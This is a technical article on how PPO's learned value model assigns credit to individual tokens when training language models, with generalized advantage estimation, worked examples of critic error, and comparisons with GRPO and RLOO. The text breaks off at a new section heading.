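# Credit assignment by PPO's learned value model, and why its estimates are inaccurate and hard to check

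## How PPO turns one final reward into credit for each token

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards to act in ways that earn more reward. Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used it widely to train large language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, the response receives a score, and PPO changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from another model trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one.

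A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the response receives only one score, when it is complete. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the typical response length at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. One line may have solved the problem, or one mistake may have ruined the response, but the score doesn't identify that line or mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

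PPO assigns credit using a second neural network, the critic, which predicts from each partial response how much reward the finished response will earn. PPO uses the differences between these predictions, or between a prediction and the final score, to determine how strongly to reinforce or discourage each token. The predictions are hard to check because each partial response normally occurs only once in training, with one outcome.

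### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to text, we have to define the states, actions and rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation, a token-level Markov decision process. The state $s_t$, or *prefix*, is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The new state $s_{t+1}$ is the old prefix with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over the next token given the prefix, with parameters $\theta$.

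Each token has a reward $r_t$. In the simplest case, $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the score of the whole response. For a problem with a checkable answer, this *outcome reward* $R$ is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Training from human preferences complicates the picture slightly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models with PPO against a reward model, a network that had learned to imitate human rankings. They also charged the policy a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the model it started from. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) writes this penalty as

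$$-\beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength. It is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a logged example in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the last token of a summary carries the reward model's score of 4.50 and the other tokens carry only their penalties. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the penalty into the training loss instead, which leaves the reward at exactly zero until the end. The arithmetic below follows that cleaner arrangement.

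### Value, action value and advantage

The *value* of a prefix is the reward to expect if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'} \;\middle|\; s_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the ways in which the policy might continue. With a 0/1 outcome reward this is simply a probability of success. A value of 0.3 means that 30 in 100 fresh continuations of this prefix, on average, would end in a correct answer. The number belongs to the prefix and the policy together. A stronger model has a higher value at the same prefix, and every training update shifts the values a little.

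The *action value* $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same expectation after the policy has also committed to the token $a_t$. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and it measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. The second equality holds because appending a token leads to one definite next prefix. Suppose that a policy at some prefix chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and that one leads to a prefix of value 0.9 and the other to a prefix of value 0.1. The value before the choice is 0.5, and the two advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the advantages at any prefix always average to zero.

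General treatments of reinforcement learning include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Ouyang et al. and Kazemnejad et al. used no discount, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 1$, so the factor disappears from the formulas.

Advantages enter training through the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters so that expected reward rises:

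$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of the token the policy chose. The advantage multiplies this gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more probable at that prefix and a negative one makes it less probable.

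Weighting every token by the total reward of the response gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy because each token's weight reflects the luck of everything before and after it. Subtracting a *baseline*, a quantity fixed before the policy draws the token, removes part of that noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the gradient terms average to zero over those tokens, even after multiplication by a constant. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this and notes that the true advantage, which uses the value as its baseline, gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true advantage is unknown during training, so PPO has to estimate it.

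### The critic

The critic $\hat V_\phi(s)$, also called the value model or value network, is a neural network with parameters $\phi$ that estimates $V(s)$. In language model training, it is normally a language model with a different output layer. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens, with a projection that outputs a single number. The critic applies this projection at every token position, so one pass over a finished response yields a prediction for every prefix.

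The critic can be a different size from the policy. The InstructGPT team used one 6-billion-parameter critic for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because the largest reward models had been unstable in training and made poor starting points for a critic. Starting the critic from the reward model became the standard choice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the Tülu 3 team did so even when training on checkable answers. Others start from the supervised model, which is the policy before reinforcement learning, and attach an output head with random weights. That head starts with no information about rewards and learns only from the responses generated during training.

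Training the critic is ordinary regression. For each prefix, PPO compares the prediction with the *return* $G_t$, the sum of the rewards that actually followed:

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T-1} r_{t'}.$$

If only the last token carries a reward, $G_t$ equals $R$ at every position. A failed response of 500 tokens therefore gives the critic 500 training examples, all with the target 0. The critic's training data don't include the probabilities it should output, but it can approach them by minimizing the squared error. With unlimited data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome, which is the success rate when every outcome is 0 or 1. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of alternative critic losses, makes this point to defend the squared error, saying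 that the loss has the right target and any difficulty is in reaching it.

Some implementations use a different target, the critic's previous prediction plus the estimated advantage. Schulman and colleagues tried both targets on robot tasks in 2015 and noticed no difference in performance.

### Generalized advantage estimation

With a critic in hand, the obvious estimate of an advantage replaces the true values in its definition by predictions. The result is the *one-step residual*

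$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_\phi(s_t).$$

For every token except the last, $r_t$ is zero, so the residual is the change in the critic's prediction across that token. No reward can follow the last token, so its residual is the outcome reward minus the critic's final prediction.

Another option is to use more real rewards before relying on a prediction. The $k$-step estimate adds the real rewards for the next $k$ tokens to the critic's prediction at the prefix ending with those tokens, then subtracts its prediction at the starting prefix. This equals the sum of $k$ consecutive residuals, because the intermediate predictions cancel in that sum. If $k$ reaches the end of the response, the estimate is the observed outcome minus the critic's prediction at the starting prefix.

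Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. The weights shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, with each additional step, and the average collapses into a short formula:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1} \hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $\hat A_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-step estimate and $l$ counts tokens forward from $t$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the residual of the token itself survives. At $\lambda = 1$ the residuals add up to

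$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V_\phi(s_t),$$

the outcome minus the prediction made before the token. Values of $\lambda$ in between mix the two. The low setting has little noise, but inaccurate predictions can bias it. The high setting has no such bias and a great deal of noise; what critic error does to the update in each case is a matter for the mathematics of the next section.

In the robot experiments of 2015, the best values of $\lambda$ mostly lay between 0.9 and 0.99. For mathematical reasoning, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched between 0.95 and 1 and chose 1, and *Start Classifying* also got its best results with $\lambda = 1$ in the policy's update. Response length matters because a $\lambda$ below 1 shrinks a residual's weight with each token of distance. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a residual 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.006, so a final reward several hundred tokens away affects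 an early token's credit almost entirely through the critic's predictions in between. With $\lambda = 1$, the final reward reaches every token undiminished, but credit then varies within a response only because the prediction subtracted at each token varies.

### An example with exact values

For example, suppose a response has four steps, each treated as a single action. The prefixes before the four steps have true values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and the critic predicts all four exactly. The answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.

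The first step leaves the probability of success at 0.5, perhaps because it only restates the problem. The second step raises it to 0.9. The third step makes a serious mistake that lowers it to 0.1, and the last step doesn't correct the mistake, so the answer is wrong. The table gives the advantage that GAE assigns to each step.

| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
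| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.90 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 (reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the credit matches what each step contributed. The advantages add up to −0.5, the reward minus the value of the prompt, so they divide the whole response's shortfall among its steps. With $\lambda = 1$, the mistake still gets the largest penalty, but the good second step gets −0.5, the same as the empty first step. PPO would make the good step less probable, even though every value in the calculation is correct. The formula gives the second step a positive advantage only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.47, far below the values in common use.

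The penalty is noise and would average out over enough data. Nine in ten continuations succeed after step 2, so across many responses that share the first two steps, the second step would receive +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 once, which averages to the correct +0.4. But a training run seldom returns to the same prefix, so the averaging has to happen across different prefixes that the network has learned to treat alike.

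### The clipped objective

The policy gradient is valid for the policy that generated the responses. After one update the policy is already a different one, yet generating text is expensive and it is tempting to reuse the same responses for several updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that doing so naively often leads to destructively large changes. PPO's remedy starts from the ratio between the token's probability under the new parameters and $p_t$, its probability when the policy generated the response,

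$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_t},$$

and maximizes

the average over all tokens of a quantity $J_t$, which depends on the sign of the advantage:

$$J_t = \hat A_t \min(\rho_t, 1+\epsilon) \;\text{ if } \hat A_t \ge 0, \qquad J_t = \hat A_t \max(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon) \;\text{ if } \hat A_t < 0.$$

This is called clipping. If the advantage is positive, any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ counts only as $1+\epsilon$, and if it is negative, any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ counts only as $1-\epsilon$. The constant $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. If a token had probability 0.30 and its advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.24, where the ratio is 0.8. Each limit applies in one direction only, which preserves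 the incentive to correct tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other tokens, no limit applies and the update pushes its probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. Clipping therefore makes training much more stable, but it doesn't affect credit assignment, because it only limits how far a token's probability moves, and $\hat A_t$ determines the direction. The second step in the example would become less likely with or without clipping.

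Many implementations clip the critic's predictions in a similar way. They calculate the squared error twice, once with the new prediction and once with that prediction held within a fixed distance of the old one, and train on the larger error.

### One training iteration

In the settings that Kazemnejad and colleagues used for mathematics problems, each iteration begins with 64 problems. The policy writes eight responses of up to 1,024 tokens each to every problem, for a total of 512 responses. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives the last token of the response a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If a response reaches the length limit, the reward goes to the token where it was cut off.

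Next the critic processes the 512 responses and outputs a prediction for every prefix. PPO computes the residuals and works backwards from the last token with the rule $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$, which gives the GAE sum in one sweep. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives the same recursion in its pseudocode. The implementation then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to mean zero and variance one. This can change an advantage's sign, since a slightly positive advantage becomes negative if the batch average was higher.

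PPO updates the parameters only at this point. It splits the batch into minibatches of 64 and goes through all of them twice, for a total of sixteen updates. Each update uses the clipped objective for the policy and the squared error for the critic. Ouyang and colleagues used the same batch and minibatch sizes but made a single pass. The policy and critic may be separate networks, as in both of these projects, or one network with two output heads and a combined loss. PPO then discards the responses, and the updated policy generates new ones.

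PPO computes advantages using the critic as it stood before training on the current batch. Schulman and colleagues explained in 2015 that if the critic first fitted the new returns perfectly, the residual would be zero at every step and the policy would learn nothing. PPO therefore assigns credit using predictions about text the critic has not yet trained on.

### Baselines without a critic

According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes of memory, including optimizer state, on top of what the policy needs. *Critic-free methods* drop the critic and compute the baseline from other responses to the same prompt.

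Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage $(R_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from $R_i$ and does not divide by the standard deviation. Leaving $R_i$ out of the baseline keeps the baseline independent of it, which avoids a small bias in GRPO.

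Suppose the failed four-step response belongs to a group of eight, of which four are correct. GRPO gives each of its four steps an advantage of −1, and RLOO gives each −4/7, or about −0.57, so neither method distinguishes the good step from the mistake. In effect, both methods estimate the value of the bare prompt and use that estimate as the baseline for every step. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ also subtracts a baseline from the final reward, but its critic lets the baseline change as the response unfolds. In the example, this removes most of the blame from the last step and puts more on the third. It doesn't change the blame on the second step, because the value before that step was still the value of the prompt.

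### Monte Carlo values

Values can also come from direct measurement. Language models have a convenience that most reinforcement learning problems lack: one can feed any prefix back to the model and let it continue afresh. Each fresh completion is a *continuation*. The average reward of $K$ continuations from the same prefix,

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k,$$

is the *Monte Carlo value* of that prefix. It is an unbiased estimate for any $K$, provided that the continuations come from the current policy under the sampling settings in question, and its standard error with a 0/1 reward is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. At a true value of 0.5 that comes to 0.17 for nine continuations and 0.03 for 256. Kazemnejad and colleagues used both numbers, nine to replace the critic during training and 256 to obtain reference values against which to judge it.

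These measurements cover only the boundaries between reasoning steps, because measuring at every token would have required far too much computation. Sampling 256 continuations per step for a twenty-step response requires 5,120 extra completions. Measuring every prefix of a 500-token response to the same precision would require 128,000.

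## What the mathematics says about critic error in PPO's updates

A critic can be badly wrong and still leave PPO's average update correct. Whether it does depends mostly on $\lambda$. The argument needs three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Critic error* is the gap between the prediction and the true value at a prefix,

$$e(s_t) = \hat V_\phi(s_t) - V(s_t).$$

*Bias* is the difference between the true policy gradient and the estimated gradient averaged over all the batches the policy could have generated. *Noise* is the variation of individual batches' estimates around that average. More data reduces noise but not bias. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues called bias more pernicious because, even with unlimited samples, it can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not a local optimum.

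### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Let $b(s_t)$ be any function of the prefix. It could be an excellent estimate of the value, a constant, or nonsense. Its contribution to the expected gradient at that prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\big] = b(s_t)\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)} = b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0.$$

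The function $b$ comes out of the average because it has the same value whichever token the policy draws. The remaining sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Schulman and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the rest of the advantage estimate may depend on the whole response, as long as it equals the action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ on average.

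PPO with $\lambda = 1$ meets that condition. Its advantage estimate is $R - \hat V_\phi(s_t)$, where the outcome $R$ averages to $Q(s_t,a_t)$ and the critic's prediction $\hat V_\phi(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix. The critic's errors therefore add noise but no bias.

At the prefix from the previous section, the policy chooses with equal probability between a token leading to a value of 0.9 and a token leading to a value of 0.1. Each sampled response gives an estimate of the gradient for the better token's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5, these estimates average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the critic predicts 0.95, the average is still 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.27, so PPO would need more than three times as many responses to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

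The proof requires that the baseline contain no information about the token or what followed it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline that violates this requirement biases the gradient and can lead the policy to a worse solution. A critic already trained on the current batch would violate it, because its parameters would reflect the outcomes of the responses it was evaluating. This is a second reason for PPO to compute advantages before it updates the critic.

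A biased advantage estimate can thus still give an unbiased gradient. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) analyzes critic-free methods that subtract a group's average reward from every token's reward. With a large group, the estimated advantage at a prefix is off by $V(s_t) - V(s_0)$ on average, which can be large late in a response. Without discounting, the gradient is still correct on average because this offset depends only on the prefix.

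### The bias when λ is below 1

With smaller values of $\lambda$, the critic's predictions about later prefixes also enter the estimate, and those prefixes contain the token that PPO is trying to judge. To find the effect, write each prediction as the true value plus its error. The one-step residual becomes

$$\delta_t = A(s_t,a_t) + e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t),$$

where the error after the last token is zero, because nothing remains to predict.

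GAE adds up the residuals with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ The true advantages of later tokens average to zero, since the policy draws those tokens from its own distribution, so only $A(s_t,a_t)$ survives from that part. Each later error $e(s_{t+m})$ appears twice, with weight $\lambda^{m-1}$ at the end of one residual and $-\lambda^m$ at the start of the next. The two weights add up to $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{m-1}$, which gives

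$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t \mid s_t,a_t\big] = A(s_t,a_t) \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m\ge 1}\lambda^{m-1} e(s_{t+m}) \,\Big|\, s_t,a_t\Big].$$

Hu and colleagues derive the same formula for a general discount factor. The term $-e(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix, so it cancels from the expected gradient. The sum over later errors generally doesn't cancel, because different tokens lead to different prefixes with different errors. This sum vanishes for every critic only when $\lambda = 1$.

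The later errors distort the update when they differ between the tokens that the policy could have chosen. In the two-token example, suppose that the critic predicts 0.5 for both of the next prefixes, whose true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The errors are −0.4 and +0.4. At $\lambda = 0$ they cancel the true advantages of +0.4 and −0.4, so with this critic both tokens get zero credit, however much data is used.

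A constant error does less damage but isn't always harmless. Suppose the critic is too high by $c$ at every prefix, and let $n = T-1-t$ be the number of prefixes after $s_t$ in the response. The two error terms combine to $-c\lambda^n$. If every continuation has the same length, this is another function of the prefix, so it cancels. If lengths vary and $\lambda$ is below 1, tokens that lead to an early finish lose more credit than tokens that lead to a long continuation. An optimistic critic therefore biases the updates towards longer responses, and a pessimistic one towards shorter ones, regardless of quality.

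Hu and colleagues also bound the error in the expected advantage by

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\max},$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest critic error at any prefix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They conclude that a larger $\lambda$ makes the estimate less sensitive to critic error. That is right with discounting, but with the usual language-model setting of $\gamma = 1$ the fraction equals 2 for every $\lambda$ below 1. Applying the same argument to a response with $n$ later prefixes gives a multiplier of $2-\lambda^n$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ and $n = 100$ the multiplier is 1.994, so in the worst case a $\lambda$ of 0.95 protects a long response hardly better than a $\lambda$ of 0.

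### The noise when λ is 1

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias, but each token's estimate then carries the full noise of a single outcome. If a prefix has a success probability of 0.5, the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one token among hundreds may change the probability by only 0.01. Measuring such an effect with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 independent continuations. All the tokens in a response also share the same outcome, so they reduce the noise less than the same number of independent samples would.

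A perfect critic doesn't solve this problem. For a 0/1 reward, the average squared credit at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\hat V_\phi(s_t))^2 \mid s_t\big] = V(s_t)\big(1-V(s_t)\big) + e(s_t)^2.$$

The first term is the unavoidable randomness of the outcome, and the second is the critic's contribution. At a value of 0.5, a critic error of 0.1 raises the total only from 0.25 to 0.26. At a value of 0.9, an error of 0.4 raises it from 0.09 to 0.25. A moderate error therefore adds little to the total when the outcome is uncertain, but a large error can make up most of it when the response has almost certainly succeeded or failed. *Le Critique* (2026), a paper on training critics for language models, likewise notes that an imperfect baseline leaves the policy gradient unbiased but may make it noisier.

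If the critic were exact, a lower $\lambda$ would greatly reduce the noise. Suppose that 500 tokens remain, the current value is 0.5, and each token contributes equally to the uncertainty about the outcome. The later advantages are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With $\lambda = 1$, all 500 contribute fully and the standard deviation is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the distant ones contribute little and the standard deviation falls to about 0.07. Measuring the effect of 0.01 would then take about 50 continuations instead of 2,500. PPO uses a $\lambda$ below 1 to get this reduction, but it depends on the critic's predictions being accurate enough to replace the outcome.

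### How the final reward fades in long responses

When only the last token carries a reward, the GAE sum splits into predicted changes and one term containing the outcome. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\lambda^l\big(\hat V_\phi(s_{t+l+1})-\hat V_\phi(s_{t+l})\big) + \lambda^{n}\big(R-\hat V_\phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

The outcome enters only through the last term, whose weight shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens still to come.

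| λ | 10 tokens later | 100 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later | 10,000 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small differences in $\lambda$ have large effects over a long response. The final reward keeps half of its direct weight across 10,000 tokens only if $\lambda$ is about 0.99993.

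The fading is harmless if the critic is exact, because the predicted changes then already contain the right credit for each token. If the critic is poor, an early token's credit consists almost entirely of the critic's errors, and the actual outcome can correct them only in later iterations, by training the critic.

Recommendations for $\lambda$ in language models therefore differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls 0.95 the standard setting and a sweet spot, arguing that the value head becomes accurate after initial training. *Le Critique* advises against lowering $\lambda$ because this biases training, and uses 1 in all its experiments. Both positions are consistent with the formula. They differ on how accurate critics become, which is an empirical question. Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0$ caused excessive bias and poor performance in simulated robots,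 with networks that were tiny by current standards and rewards at every step.

### The four-step example with a flat critic

The example in the previous section used exact values. Suppose instead that the critic predicts 0.5 at every prefix, an extreme case of a failing that the next section traces to the critic's training data. The response is the same as before, with a second step that improves it, a third that makes a serious mistake, and a wrong answer.

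| Step | Critic error before the step | True advantage | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the flat critic gives every step −0.5, just as a constant baseline of 0.5 would, whereas the exact critic gave the mistake −0.9 and the last step −0.1. The expected update is still correct, but estimating it takes more responses. One in ten continuations after the mistake succeeds, so the mistaken step receives 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average. The policy's choices at that prefix as a whole succeed nine times in ten and receive +0.4 on average. The difference is −0.8, which is the mistake's true advantage.

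With $\lambda = 0$, all the blame goes to the last step instead of the mistake. The prediction is 0.5 before and after the third step whatever the policy writes there, so the same would be true of every other response with that prefix, and no amount of data would teach the policy to avoid the mistake.

At intermediate values of $\lambda$, a critic that predicts a constant $c$ assigns credit by position, because the GAE formula reduces to $\lambda^n(R-c)$, where $n$ is the token's distance from the outcome. In a 500-token response with $\lambda = 0.95$, any token followed by more than 58 others gets less than a twentieth of the last token's credit, even if it contains the decisive error. The expected update also depends on response length, because a success reinforces an early token more if it comes soon, and a failure discourages the token less if it comes late.

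### Gradient error in a single batch

PPO never computes the expected gradient. It computes an average over one batch, in which critic errors don't cancel completely. At $\lambda = 1$, as Wang and colleagues point out, the credits of neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_\phi(s_t).$$

If the critic predicts a rise in value where the true value falls, it reverses which of the two tokens gets more credit in that response. Averaging over many responses removes this effect, but it remains in the individual update.

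Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, calculate the resulting error at $\lambda = 1$. They compare the gradient computed with the critic to the gradient that exact values would have given for the same responses. Let the batch contain $N$ responses, with $m_i$ prefixes in response $i$. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen token and $e_{i,t}$ the critic error at its prefix. A bar denotes an average over one response, and $e^\circ_{i,t} = e_{i,t} - \bar e_i$ is the error that remains after subtracting the response's average error. The difference between the two gradients is then exactly

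$$\Delta g = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar z_i\,\bar e_i + w_i\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_t \big(z_{i,t}-\bar z_i\big)\,e^{\circ}_{i,t}.$$

The response-mean part, $\bar z_i\,\bar e_i$, arises when the critic's estimates for a response are too high or too low on average, so the update pushes all the response's tokens too hard or too weakly. The within-response part, $w_i$, arises when the critic misjudges how value rises and falls within a response, so the update shifts credit from some tokens to others.

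In the four-step example, the flat critic's errors are 0, 0, −0.4 and +0.4. They average to zero, so the response-mean part is zero and the whole gradient error comes from within the response. For a batch consisting of this response alone, the error is $0.1\,z_3 - 0.1\,z_4$. The update discourages the mistake too little and the harmless last step too much. A critic that predicted every change correctly but was 0.2 too high throughout would instead have all its error in the response mean.

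The critic's mean squared error splits in the same way, and Li and colleagues use this to bound the gradient error. Each part of the gradient error is at most the root-mean-square critic error of that kind multiplied by the typical size of the corresponding log-probability gradients. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues left open how value error relates to gradient error, and the bounds are only half an answer. An accurate critic guarantees a small gradient error, but an inaccurate one can also produce a small error, since the positive and negative contributions may largely cancel. The bounds also don't shrink as the batch grows, whereas the actual error under on-policy sampling falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of independent responses.

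The two parts don't generally average to zero on their own. A response's average error isn't a valid baseline for a token because it depends on prefixes that come after that token. For responses of equal length, the sum of the two parts does average to zero.

### Where PPO departs from the proof

The cancellation is exact for a plain policy gradient computed on responses generated by the current policy. PPO meets these conditions at the start of an iteration. In the sixteen-update recipe described earlier, only the first update uses the policy that generated the responses.

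During the rest of the first pass, the policy has changed but has not yet trained on the responses in the next minibatch. Multiplying by the probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the change by turning an average over the old policy's tokens into an average over the new policy's, and the baseline still drops out. This reasoning fails on the second pass because the policy has already adjusted to these tokens and outcomes, which means its log-probability gradients are no longer independent of the sample.

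Clipping breaks the cancellation more directly. The proof relies on the contributions of all possible tokens at a prefix, and clipping removes some of them according to the sign of the advantage. In the two-token example, if earlier updates have raised the better token's probability from 0.5 to 0.65, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.7, both outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose that $\lambda = 0$ and the critic predicts the values of both next prefixes exactly. If it also predicts the current prefix's value correctly, the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4, so clipping removes both gradients and the policy does not change. If it instead predicts 0.95 for the current prefix, the advantages are −0.05 and −0.85. Clipping then removes the worse token's gradient but keeps the better token's, which lowers the better token's probability. Without clipping, both critics would have produced the same expected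 update.

At $\lambda = 1$ this kind of reversal is harder to produce. With a 0/1 reward and predictions strictly between 0 and 1, $R - \hat V_\phi(s_t)$ is positive for every token of a correct response and negative for every token of a wrong one, so the critic can change the size of the credit but not its sign. Clipping still disturbs the average update, because the contributions that remain no longer sum to zero.

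Hu and colleagues show that PPO improves steadily towards an optimal policy if the critic is perfect, which no trained critic is. They find no such guarantee for token-level methods that combine clipping with a group-average baseline, because clipping prevents the offset $V(s_t)-V(s_0)$ from cancelling. Many training runs with these methods succeed despite the missing guarantee.

Averaging over tokens has a smaller effect of the same kind. Some implementations divide each response's contribution by its length, which depends on tokens written after the prefix. The baseline's weight then depends on which token the policy chose, so its contribution no longer averages exactly to zero.

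Advantage normalization, the batch-wide rescaling from the previous section, can remove some critic errors but can also slow learning. If the critic is 0.2 too high at every prefix and $\lambda = 1$, every advantage is 0.2 too low, and subtracting the batch average removes the error completely. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the step size, so critic errors that increase the spread of the advantages make the policy learn more slowly. Hu and colleagues find that dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt's group breaks their convergence proof, while using one for the whole batch preserves the conditions the proof needs.

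Subtracting the batch's average advantage during normalization doesn't remove critic errors that vary from prefix to prefix, and with these errors it can flip the sign of a token's advantage even at $\lambda = 1$. Suppose a correct response passes through a prefix whose true value is 0.5, but the critic predicts 0.95. The next token gets an advantage of +0.05 instead of +0.5. If the average advantage in the batch is +0.1, subtracting it leaves −0.05, and PPO lowers the probability of a token from a correct response.

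## Why one outcome per response teaches the critic little about single steps

In the last section's extreme, invented example, a flat critic missed a mistake that cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1. Trained critics show a milder form of this failing, which Li and colleagues call *value flattening*. The critic's predictions stay nearly constant within a response while Monte Carlo values change sharply. This is probably largely because the training data contain only one outcome per response and rarely include the same prefix twice.

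### One label per prefix

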